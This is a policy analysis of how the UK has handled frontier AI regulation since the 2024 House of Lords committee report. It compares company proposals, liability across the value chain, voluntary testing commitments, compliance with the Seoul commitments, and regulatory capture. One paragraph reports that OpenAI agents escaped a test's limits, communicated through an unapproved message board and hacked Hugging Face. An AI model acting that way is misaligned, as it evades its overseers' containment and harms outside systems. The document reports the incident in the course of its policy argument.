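Suppose a company with 40 employees has rented a computing centre and trained a model that finds software flaws better than any on sale. The company hopes to release the model next month, and a firm that makes software for hospitals wants to build on it. If the model is capable enough to cross any threshold, the four proposals would work as follows.

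| Proposal | Who must act | When | What could stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The operator of the computing centre, the company and a licensing authority | The operator before training; the company before release | Refusal of a licence |
| Meta | The company, then a regulator | The company before release; the regulator afterwards | The company's own finding that the model does not meet the standard |
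| Google DeepMind | The hospital software firm and the health regulator | When someone puts the model to a regulated use | Nothing specific to the model, though the regulator could block the hospital product |
| OpenAI | The company and independent testers | Before release | Not stated |

Under Microsoft's proposal, the company might run out of money while waiting for a decision. It would probably also have to give up any plan to publish the model's weights, because a requirement to protect the model from theft would make little sense if anyone could download it. The advantage is that an outside authority could block a dangerous release, a power that none of the other three companies clearly proposed.

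Under Meta's proposal, the company could release the model on time if it had finished its assessment. If the tests showed that the model could help someone break into hospital networks, the agreed standard might require more safeguards, but the company would apply that standard to its own results while its income depended on the outcome. A regulator might read the assessment months later. It could then order changes to a model that ran only on the company's computers, but it could not retrieve published weights.

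Google DeepMind's approach would interfere least with the release. The hospital software firm would have to satisfy the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which told the committee that it had the equivalent of one and a half specialists in AI governance and two data scientists. If a criminal used the model to attack a bank, the police could pursue them under existing law, but only after the attack.

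Under OpenAI's proposal, outside experts would try to make the model misbehave, and the company would take some account of their findings. OpenAI did not describe the law that would determine whether it had to invite the experts or could overrule them.

California addressed the problem of small firms by limiting its law's most demanding duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The company in this example would be exempt from those duties, although its model would be as good at finding flaws as a much larger developer's.

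### Liability from developer to user

Harding told Sherman and Larter that liability was one of the trickiest problems these models raised, because so many companies might contribute to one product. She asked whether the model's developer or the application's developer should bear all of the liability, or whether they should share it.

Sherman thought responsibility lay "at every level of the chain". The developer of a model is responsible for its training data and for being open about what it can and cannot do. He compared the model to the language centre of a brain, and said another company, the deployer, might put it into a consumer product. The deployer must make sure that the model suits the purpose, as with product liability today. Users are responsible if they apply the technology irresponsibly. Larter agreed, and stressed that developers must explain how customers should and should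 not use a model. Deployers would then answer for their own decisions about where to use it.

This is a reasonable account of who ought to be careful, but it would not settle a claim for damages. If the hospital software gave dangerous advice, the supplier could blame the model and the developer could blame the supplier for using it in medicine, both with some justification. Microsoft's written evidence had explained that developers cannot see many of the uses of their models, and Zoë Webster of BT had explained that deployers cannot see how the developer trained and tested the model. The Alan Turing Institute called this the problem of "many hands". Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital described the developer's responsibility for later use as a "grey zone", particularly if a customer had altered the model.

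Companies can settle some of this by contract. Larter mentioned that Microsoft had promised to take on the legal risk if a customer faced a copyright claim over the output of one of its Copilots. The promise covers only copyright claims against customers, so it gives no new rights to a patient, who has no contract with Microsoft and whose injury has nothing to do with copyright.

John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, said that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, for instance in maintenance. He did not think LLMs were directly comparable, but considered them "far too complex to transfer liability to the user". He suggested that the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, should examine the position of companies that customise other companies' models.

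Regulators were not much clearer about how much of the AI value chain their powers covered. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, believed it could act across the "entirety of the value chain", and the Equality and Human Rights Commission took a similar view. Ofcom, the communications regulator, said it concentrated on services closer to the public.

The committee concluded that developers bear some responsibility, because they can foresee misuse and give their customers limited information. It could not say how far their liability went. It recommended that the Law Commission review liability across the whole value chain, including open-access models, and asked the Government for an initial position and a timetable. *Model behaviour* (2024), published by Technology's Legal Edge, welcomed the idea of a review and cited the Law Commission's earlier work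 on autonomous vehicles.

Donelan largely accepted the diagnosis in her reply of April 2024. She said businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for risks from a model's training that they could neither fully understand nor reduce, and that this might be discouraging them from adopting it. The Government was relying on existing law and regulators, but she acknowledged that the law made it hard to hold developers to account for some of the risks they created. She said ministers were engaging legal experts to review liability, but did not promise to refer the question to the Law Commission. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' legal news service, noted that the Government was considering binding requirements on developers, possibly with new regulatory powers. In July 2025 the Law Commission published a discussion paper on AI and the law that examined gaps in liability but made no proposals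 for reform.

### The committee's recommendations

The committee did not adopt any company's scheme in full. It wanted the UK to "forge its own path" instead of copying the EU, the United States or China, because the UK did not have the EU's large customer base, America's market power or China's political aims. It also advised against extensive legislation solely for LLMs, because it considered the technology too new and the risk of stifling innovation too great.

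Witnesses disagreed about when to regulate. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued for starting early and said that developers should not have a "free pass". Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries warned that hasty rules can discourage useful work, while late ones have to undo business models that companies have already built. Arnav Joshi of the law firm Clifford Chance noted that the EU's legislation, begun in 2019, would not take effect until around 2025.

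The committee's immediate priority was accredited standards and common auditing methods. A standard defines good practice, for instance in handling training data or reporting incidents, and an audit checks whether a company follows it. The committee thought it impractical for sector regulators to evaluate every model and every use themselves. Accredited private firms could do much of the checking, as they do in finance, and would act as the independent auditor that Sherman's version lacked. The committee also expected standards to help with liability by establishing what people could reasonably expect of each company in the chain.

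The committee also suggested that developers publish key information on model cards in a consistent way, which would give BT and other deployers some of the facts they lacked. It further suggested that the Government require bidders for relevant public contracts to meet high standards. A company that ignored the standards would then lose business even if it broke no law. The committee warned that audits must not become "tick‑box exercises", which is a real danger when nobody has agreed what counts as a safe result.

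The committee recommended giving regulators standardised powers to gather information about AI and carry out technical audits, with penalties severe enough to deter serious wrongdoing. It had found large differences between the regulators. Ofcom employed 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission had no data scientists or AI governance specialists. The White Paper had promised a central team to support and coordinate the regulators, but eight months later, in November 2023, the regulators who gave evidence did not seem to know what was happening with it. The Government said the team had 23 staff.

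Together, these proposals most resembled Meta's scheme of standards and records, combined with Google DeepMind's preference for sector regulators. The committee moved towards Microsoft's position only in its separate call for mandatory safety tests on the riskiest models.

Donelan agreed that a law solely for LLMs would be premature, though she expected every country eventually to place binding requirements on the most capable systems. She announced £10 million to prepare regulators for AI and admitted that it would not fix everything. An equal split among the UK's 90 or so regulators would have given each about £110,000. The committee wanted regulators to have standardised powers, but she promised only to review gaps in their powers. She favoured an industry-led process for setting standards, with other groups taking part, and pointed to the AI Standards Hub that the Government had helped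 set up in 2022.

### The companies' positions by 2026

OpenAI moved furthest from its 2023 position. In March 2025 it urged the US Government to override state AI laws and offer developers a voluntary partnership. In May, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. He had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier. OpenAI did accept some legal duties. It signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the governance framework it published in May 2026 was meant to comply with that code and with California's law. Both require developers to assess risks and document what they have done, but neither requires a licence, roughly as Sherman had proposed.

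Meta nevertheless refused to sign the EU code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Sherman had cited the EU's proposals to the committee as an example of assessment without licensing, so Meta rejected a detailed version of the kind of system he had recommended. Meta could consistently support the principle while objecting to the terms, and the Act applied to it whether or not it signed.

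Microsoft signed the code, consistent with Larter's wish for rules that work across borders. The code does not require licences, so signing it does not show whether the company still wanted them.

Google also signed, but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. Its position on British regulation had hardly changed. On 21 January 2026, Alexandria Walden, its global head of human rights, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that she supported the UK's "context-based approach". She said lawmakers should check for genuine gaps before adding to existing law, because "anything that is illegal without AI is also illegal with AI" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025; the heading gives the wrong year).

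Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws told Walden about a police force that had relied on an AI-generated account of trouble at a football match that never took place, and asked, "Who do we sue?" Walden talked about watermarks for synthetic images, Gemini's notice that it may make mistakes, and its links to sources. Kennedy then asked who would be responsible if an accountant using AI told a client to pay £5,000 in tax that the client did not owe. Walden said that the bodies regulating tax advisers should issue guidance on how their members use AI. She did not say when Google itself would be liable.

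## Why the committee called reliance on voluntary commitments naïve

The developers described safety work they had chosen to do. In 2023 no UK law required a company to test a language model for dangerous abilities, show the Government the results or delay a release that worried officials, and ministers relied on companies' promises. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee welcomed these promises but wrote that it would be "naïve to believe voluntary agreements will suffice in the long‑term". It asked the Government to make safety tests compulsory for the riskiest models. Nearly three years later, the companies have kept many of their promises, and the UK still has no such law.

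### What the companies had promised by the end of 2023

The most detailed promises were the eight commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made at the White House on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including Cohere, IBM and Stability AI, joined in September. OpenAI told the committee that the commitments covered safety, security and trust. For safety, companies would red-team their models, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. For security, they would protect unreleased weights from theft and encourage outsiders to report flaws. For trust, they would help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, publish a report on each significant new model, study harms to society, and build systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

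Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than the best then available. Each company chose its own outside testers, and the text set no pass mark for tests and no deadline for reports. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force. The commitments gave nobody in Britain a right to enforce them. A company that broke them risked bad publicity and perhaps, if it had misled customers, a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission.

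The companies had also promised to set up or join a body that would develop shared safety standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI told the committee that it was working with other developers through the forum on best practices, and that the forum had recently hired an executive director, Chris Meserole. Members could use the forum to agree on what makes a good test and to pay for research, but it had no power to inspect a member or stop a release.

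The promises to the UK were about access. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the Government early access to their models for research and safety purposes. At Bletchley Park on 2 November, a larger group of companies agreed to work with governments on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The Government recorded this in a chair's statement, the host's summary of the discussion. The statement did not specify which version of a model a company should hand over, how long testers would have it or whether they could examine it without its filters.

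People in Westminster then described the understanding in different ways. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee referred to pledges of "increased emphasis on AI safety testing and research". Viscount Camrose told the committee that the largest developers had "all agreed to hand over their safety plans and models". Greg Clark, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said in a May 2024 statement published by Wired-Gov that developers had agreed to submit new models to the AI Safety Institute. A company that spent more on research but kept a single new model from the institute could satisfy the Lords committee's description, but it would break the agreement Clark described.

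| Promise | Companies | What a company was to do | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven, then eight more | Test models, protect weights, share information and publish reports | Bad publicity; possibly a US case for misleading customers |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Four founders | Help to develop common methods and fund research | No penalty |
| Bletchley understanding, November 2023 | Mostly American, with Mistral AI of France | Work with governments on tests before and after release | No penalty, unless the release broke an existing rule |

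### The committee's argument

Few companies had made voluntary commitments to the UK. On 28 November Baroness Stowell asked Camrose whether Chinese firms had signed the testing agreements. "No—not with us, anyway," he replied. The committee thought China would probably produce highly capable models, and that it was unwise to assume the riskiest ones would come only from countries such as the United States, where the UK could draw on goodwill and long relationships.

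The committee also doubted that the existing promises would last. Eleven days before Camrose appeared, OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman. The committee took this as proof that the people ministers make deals with "can change overnight", and that their successors may think differently. It added that governments and technology companies around the world had spent 25 years in controversy and litigation, so the friendly mood of 2023 was unlikely to last forever.

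The committee based the next step of its argument on the report's chapter on risk. The Government's Chief Scientific Adviser knew of no agreed warning signs of a catastrophe, and the committee could not rule out a sudden leap in what models could do. It was particularly concerned about models that could plan a task and carry it out through other software without supervision. Officials might therefore learn of a dangerous ability only shortly before a model went on sale, or afterwards.

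The Government would then have had little power to respond. The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what sanction a company would face if it declined to follow the Government's safety suggestions. Camrose said the company might be breaking an existing rule. If not, he said, its refusal would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate", and to do so quickly. But people could download a model before Parliament passed even an urgent bill. The committee noted that bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive have comparable powers over other products, but it found none designed for a technology used on this scale in every sector.

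The committee therefore concluded that the Government needed legal powers before an emergency. Its strongest points concern sudden capabilities and missing powers. The point about 25 years of litigation is weaker, because most of those disputes concerned competition, privacy and online content, and a company can fight a regulator over its market share while still allowing its models to be tested. The OpenAI example is also less clear than it looked, since Altman returned within five days. The committee cited no broken promises. It was writing less than three months after Bletchley, so its argument was a forecast of how companies would behave under pressure.

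The argument about China proves less than the committee wanted. It shows that promises from American companies are not enough, but a British law would not bind a laboratory in Beijing that had no business in the UK. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain and require websites within its reach to remove dangerous weights, but it could not force a foreign developer to submit a model it gave away abroad. A law would have filled part of the gap the committee identified, mainly for companies that wanted British customers.

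### The tests the committee proposed

The committee asked for mandatory tests of "high‑risk high‑impact" models. Developers would share the results with the Government and, where appropriate, with regulators. It wanted the Government to have clearly defined powers to make a company follow safety recommendations, suspend a model's release, order its recall and tell websites to take it down. The committee tied these powers, or at least the last of them, to "a credible threat to public safety".

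The AI Safety Institute would decide which models the rules covered and what they had to achieve, after consulting companies, regulators and civil society. It would combine several measures, such as computing power and capability, and change them as the technology changed. The committee insisted that the tests must not create undue barriers for new companies, particularly those offering open-access models.

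Other witnesses had suggested something similar. Baoli Zhao, an AI entrepreneur, thought the White Paper should have given more attention to "mandatory compliance testing". Martin Hosken, an industry expert, warned against over-regulation but listed compulsory impact assessments as an option. The committee also had an American precedent in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A president can therefore withdraw such a rule almost as suddenly as a company can drop a voluntary commitment, whereas a British government would have to ask Parliament to repeal an Act.

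Suppose the institute tests a model a week before its launch and finds that it can break into software used by hospitals. The developer sees the same results but decides that its filters are good enough. Under the 2023 arrangements, ministers could ask for a delay, complain in public or look for an existing rule that the launch would break. Under the committee's proposal, they could order a further safeguard or suspend the launch. If the danger appeared later, they could order a recall, although this would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

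The committee did not say whether the institute, the developer or a private laboratory would run the tests under its proposal, or who could suspend a release. It set no time limit for a decision and no route of appeal, both of which would matter greatly to a small company with one product. The proposal was also in some tension with the committee's opposition, elsewhere in the report, to extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs. Ministers could hardly suspend a release without new legal powers. A short Act covering a handful of models could create those powers and still be consistent with the committee's advice, but the committee did not describe one.

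### The case for waiting

Camrose told the committee that the Government had "no philosophical objection" to legislation if knowledge and evidence supported it. He said that evidence did not yet exist anywhere in the world for frontier AI, a technology "fully understood by precisely nobody". He preferred to test models under voluntary agreements and learn from the results, so that any later law would be better designed. He also thought this approach "brings the industry with us". He expected binding requirements eventually but would not name a date.

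His official Lizzie Greenhalgh said that a law can take a long time to pass, whereas voluntary agreements let the institute "crack on with things right now". In November 2023 this was a good reason to begin with voluntary agreements, because the institute was about a month old and needed models to examine before it could advise anyone on how to test them. But the Government could have drafted a bill at the same time instead of putting it off.

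The committee knew the danger of legislating too early. It opened its report with the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle waving a flag. But it also cited the seatbelt, which was invented in 1885 and which British drivers did not have to wear until 1983.

An Act that prescribed particular tests in 2024 might well have become outdated, as the red flag requirement did. OpenAI had admitted that measuring the most serious risks was an immature science, and developers have since replaced many of their tests. Parliament could instead give ministers the power to delay a release, let the institute revise the tests as the science improved, and require companies to give access to their models. The committee proposed much the same when it asked for metrics that "can adapt to fast‑moving changes".

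A better objection to the power of suspension is that the science is immature. If the tests are unreliable, an official may hold back a harmless product at great cost to its developer, or approve a dangerous one and give customers false confidence. The requirement for a credible threat reduces the first risk but not the second. Even so, ministers who wait for the experts to agree may never act. In October 2026, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, still found disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

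The remaining argument was that the companies were cooperating. Camrose believed they were working with the Government in "a spirit of openness", and he pointed out that they had agreed voluntarily to hand over their models. The Bishop of Leeds was not reassured. He said it sounded as if the Government could gain some control over the technology but not over "the commercial drive" behind it. Camrose answered that he would not call commerce the principal driver, but a few months later his department was more worried about the commercial drive than he had been.

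### The Government's reply on testing

Donelan accepted much of the committee's reasoning in her formal reply of April 2024. She agreed that voluntary measures were making AI safer for now, but expected binding rules to follow. She acknowledged that "intense competition between companies" to release increasingly capable systems meant the Government would have to monitor closely whether they kept their commitments.

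The disagreement was about timing. Donelan said the Government would not "rush to regulate" before it fully understood the risks and how well the remedies worked, because it might choose the wrong measures. She said there might be a case for future rules on transparency and accountability that applied only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. She promised an update on those developers' responsibilities by the end of the year.

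She did not respond to the individual powers the committee had requested, including powers to suspend a release, order a recall or tell websites to remove a model. She pointed instead to the institute, which had taken on 30 technical experts, and to a new agreement with the United States to develop tests together. These steps answered the complaint that the science was immature, but they did not help an official act on a worrying result that the developer disputed. The Conservatives lost the general election in July, before the promised update was due.

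### Access to models after Bletchley

The first public doubts about the Bletchley understanding appeared that spring. Politico reported in April that the institute had been unable to test some leading models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Computer Weekly reported in May that the Commons science committee had raised the matter in its final report before the election. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the MPs regarded refusing access as a breach of what the companies had agreed at the summit. They wanted the next government to name any developer that refused.

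The MPs were relying on press reports, and the companies could reply that they had never accepted a fixed procedure. A developer may finish a model only days before its launch, while a careful test for biological or cyber risks takes weeks. Testers may also need the model without its filters. Nobody had settled these details in November 2023, so it was hard to say whether a company that offered testers a few days with the finished product had kept its promise.

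The British institute's access to models then improved. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to the minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). It continued to receive important models through 2026, and it reported that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

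This is evidence for Camrose's view. The companies gave a government body something valuable without any law, and the institute gained the experience that he had said a law would need. But Parliament cannot learn from the total how many models the institute saw before release, how many it asked for and did not get, or what happened when a developer rejected its advice. In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation still did not guarantee access before release or action when official and company assessments differed.

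In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unapproved message board and hacked Hugging Face. The Lords committee had barely considered this kind of problem. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, Clark's successor as chair of the science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether companies had to report such incidents.

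A duty to test models before release would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since the company was still running its own tests on the agents. The Lords committee proposed powers that dealt mainly with models being prepared for release or already released. The Commons trade committee listed the lack of controls on training and internal use as a separate gap in the law, along with the lack of compulsory incident reports.

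### The Seoul commitments and the companies' record

At the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The group included Zhipu AI of China, so the commitments partly answered the committee's point about coverage. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese.

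In March 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Eight of the 20 signatories had therefore missed the deadline, and they faced no penalty. The twelve included the best-known American developers, which had the most capable models and the most to lose from bad publicity. Each company still set its own limits and could revise them.

Sixty parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments in its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had made the model available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. The company defended its testing and had called the early version experimental, so the dispute was partly about what counts as a release. The "experimental" label makes little difference to a member of the public who can already use the model. In the White House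 commitments, Google had promised a report on every significant new public release but set no deadline, so it could publish late and still maintain that it had kept its promise.

OpenAI took advantage of a different uncertainty, over which models its promise covered. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that the model was not a frontier model. That may have been a fair description, but it meant that OpenAI decided for itself when its promise applied.

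In August 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues made the most comprehensive attempt to measure compliance, scoring 16 companies on the White House commitments. They broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only slightly above 50 per cent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven of them scored zero.

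The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so a firm with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero. The figures therefore show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company protected its model weights, not that eleven companies left theirs unprotected. A minister cannot decide whether voluntary commitments are enough unless someone can check them, and there was almost no public information on weight security.

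The record broadly supports the committee's forecast, though less strongly than the word "naïve" suggests. The leading companies did much of what they had promised, and none is publicly known to have released a model despite a British warning. They were least reliable on deadlines and documents, where delay helped them commercially and did them little harm. The committee worried most about a case in which officials find a serious danger and the developer wants to go ahead anyway. No such case has become public, so nobody knows whether a developer would keep its promise.

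### Binding rules abroad and the missing UK bill

The EU's AI Act has turned some of these promises into legal duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall, powers similar to those the Lords committee wanted British ministers to have.

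California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. A developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, so a three-week delay could now lead to a penalty. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. US federal policy still relies on voluntary commitments. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

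The UK once seemed likely to legislate sooner. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July mentioned legislation. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would turn the existing voluntary agreements into legal obligations and make the institute independent of ministers. The Government then postponed the bill. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would receive statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). This was essentially the approach of the 2023 White Paper, and it left the same gap in covering abilities that a model has in every product that uses it.

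Members of both Houses kept asking for more. In a Lords debate on AI regulation on 4 June, one speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that the Government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Joint Committee wanted a new oversight body responsible for the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

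The Government's position wavered. In September a spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government that could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. The Government nonetheless proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that month. Smith wrote in a critical comment article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), that the clause would give the Government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

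On 13 October the Commons trade committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, after hearing from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. It said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would compare the bill's proposed protections with this evidence. In November it found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Several matched what the Lords had requested in 2024: safety evidence before release, legal powers to obtain models, the power to stop a deployment and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

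By December ministers had decided to seek an international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the Government would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common safeguards before introducing its own AI law. This reversed the order the previous Government had accepted. The Lords committee had warned in 2024 that international cooperation would probably be slow and "must not delay domestic action", and Donelan had agreed.

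On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He told the BBC that no country could pass such a law alone, and that the UK might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems. A few days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

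Camrose had said in 2023 that the Government did not yet know enough to legislate, whereas Reynolds argued that the UK is not powerful enough to legislate alone. If Reynolds is right, the institute's access depends on the companies' goodwill, and the committee was justified in calling that access insecure. But a law that drove the companies away could leave the institute with fewer models to test.

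Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons trade committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The leading American developers have continued to sell their models in the EU under its binding rules, which supports his argument. But the EU is a much larger market, as the Lords committee had recognised.

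## Regulatory capture: the charge, the evidence and the remedies

The committee wanted ministers to have more power over AI developers. It also feared that the largest developers would help write the rules and that those rules would protect them from competition. In February 2024 it called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing" and asked for urgent safeguards. It had enough evidence to justify precautions, but no evidence that any company had already captured British AI policy.

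### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they govern instead of the public. The best-known version of the idea is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, for instance by persuading the state to keep out new competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

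Neither ordinary lobbying nor honest reliance on industry expertise meets that test. A company that asks a minister for a lighter rule is trying to influence policy, as is a charity that asks for a stricter one, and the minister can refuse both. An official drafting a safety test may have to ask a developer how long the test takes to run, because hardly anyone else knows. The danger begins when the official cannot check the answer and hears from nobody who would dispute it, since the result may be a test that only that developer can afford to pass.

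The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee named three ways regulatory capture can happen. Companies may lobby for rules that suit them. Officials who lack technical knowledge may come to rely on a narrow pool of private experts. Groupthink may also set in, so that one viewpoint dominates and nobody systematically challenges it. On groupthink, the committee cited earlier parliamentary work on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war.

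Of the three, only lobbying requires a company to want a particular outcome, so the committee wrote of "inadvertent" capture. Carpenter and Moss would not count this as capture, because nobody intends it. The committee's broader meaning is useful for designing safeguards, since a bad rule does the same damage whether or not anyone planned it. But it also makes the charge easy to make and hard to refute, because a critic can describe almost any policy that a large company likes as captured.

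### The witnesses and their interests

The committee reported "mounting concern" about regulatory capture, citing four sources from its written and oral evidence: the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, the industry body OpenUK, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the technology company Nquiring Minds.

Lawrence told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that big technology companies wanted to keep their systems closed "because they do not want to be disrupted", and warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". He said open-source software had once allowed Google to compete with Microsoft, but gave no example of a rule that the industry had captured. He was speaking independently, though he held a chair named after DeepMind, had worked on machine learning at Amazon, and had sat on the AI Council, an advisory body that ministers had since disbanded. Any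 bias from his links with the companies would probably have made him less likely to give this warning.

OpenUK, which represents people and businesses working with open technology, wrote that overly complex and prescriptive legislation would "create regulatory capture", because only a few companies would be able to comply and take on the legal risk. A law could have this effect even if no company had influenced it. OpenUK had an interest in light rules for open models and had partnered with Meta on the release of Llama 2, a partnership it disclosed in its submission. It also told the committee that Llama 2's licence was not truly open source and that companies could gain commercially by blurring the term, so it was not simply repeating Meta's case.

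Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned that governments must not let large AI companies establish a "government-protected cartel" because of "speculative claims of AI risk". The firm invests in technology companies from their earliest stages, lists AI first among its fields and says it manages $42 billion. Safety rules that are expensive for start-ups could reduce the value of its investments. In August 2025 it also sought to influence regulation by helping to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed strict AI laws.

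The firm has continued to argue that regulation favours large companies. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote in *The Evidence Gap*, published on the firm's website, that a patchwork of American state laws would make it harder for start-ups to compete with "deep-pocketed platforms". They also complained that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs of such laws against the benefits. If so, the firm's own claims about how a particular law would affect start-ups are also uncertain.

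The committee cited the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against monopolies, which was concerned that established firms might use their wealth to sway regulators and might draw attention away from present problems by talking about "far-off, improbable risks". The institute had no AI product to protect, but it did have a cause, and its argument about AI closely resembles those it makes about other concentrated industries.

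The claim about distraction has some force, because a developer may well prefer discussing future models to discussing copyright or bias in the products it already sells. But commercial self-interest does not explain the warnings of catastrophe from several people who had no model to sell. Stuart Russell, an academic, told the committee that the companies were building their systems in the wrong way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, as Lord Strasburger reminded the House (Hansard).

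In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture by talking up the dangers of AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the accusation preposterous. Neither man was a neutral judge, because Meta stood to lose from restrictions on open models and Google DeepMind stood to gain from them.

### Congressional staff and the industry groups

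The committee found two other signs of growing private influence. The first came from the United States, where Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies were helping to pay for congressional staff who worked on AI. The money went through a fellowship programme run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which places specialists in politicians' offices. This was the committee's most concrete example of legislators relying on industry for technical knowledge. A fellow may give impartial advice that leaves a legislator much better informed. The report did not show that a fellow had changed a bill in a sponsor's favour, and the committee cited no similar scheme in Whitehall.

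The second sign was the growth of industry groups. The Frontier Model Forum already brought together Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In December 2023 Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, which promoted "open science" and had more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including universities and Stability AI. The committee presented the two groups as representing the closed and open sides of the market. Both said they wanted to work with or inform policymakers. A minister who heard only from the forum might conclude that safety required secure laboratories and extensive testing, which its members could afford, while one who heard only from the alliance might see restrictions on sharing models as the main danger.

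The groups also did research and developed common methods, which governments needed. Their existence is evidence of organised influence, but they wanted partly different things, so each gave officials a reason to question the other. The division became less clear when Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, which increased the risk that officials would hear only what the largest companies agreed on.

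### Risk and proof

None of this shows that capture had happened in Britain. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported, the UK had no law specifically for language models, so there was no such law for companies to have shaped. But the committee showed that the conditions for capture existed. Hogarth told members that when he arrived at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), he found one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the Secretary of State. Sam Cannicott, a DSIT official, told the committee that the work of evaluating frontier models "really only sits in the hands of industry", and added that the new institute was building an independent view.

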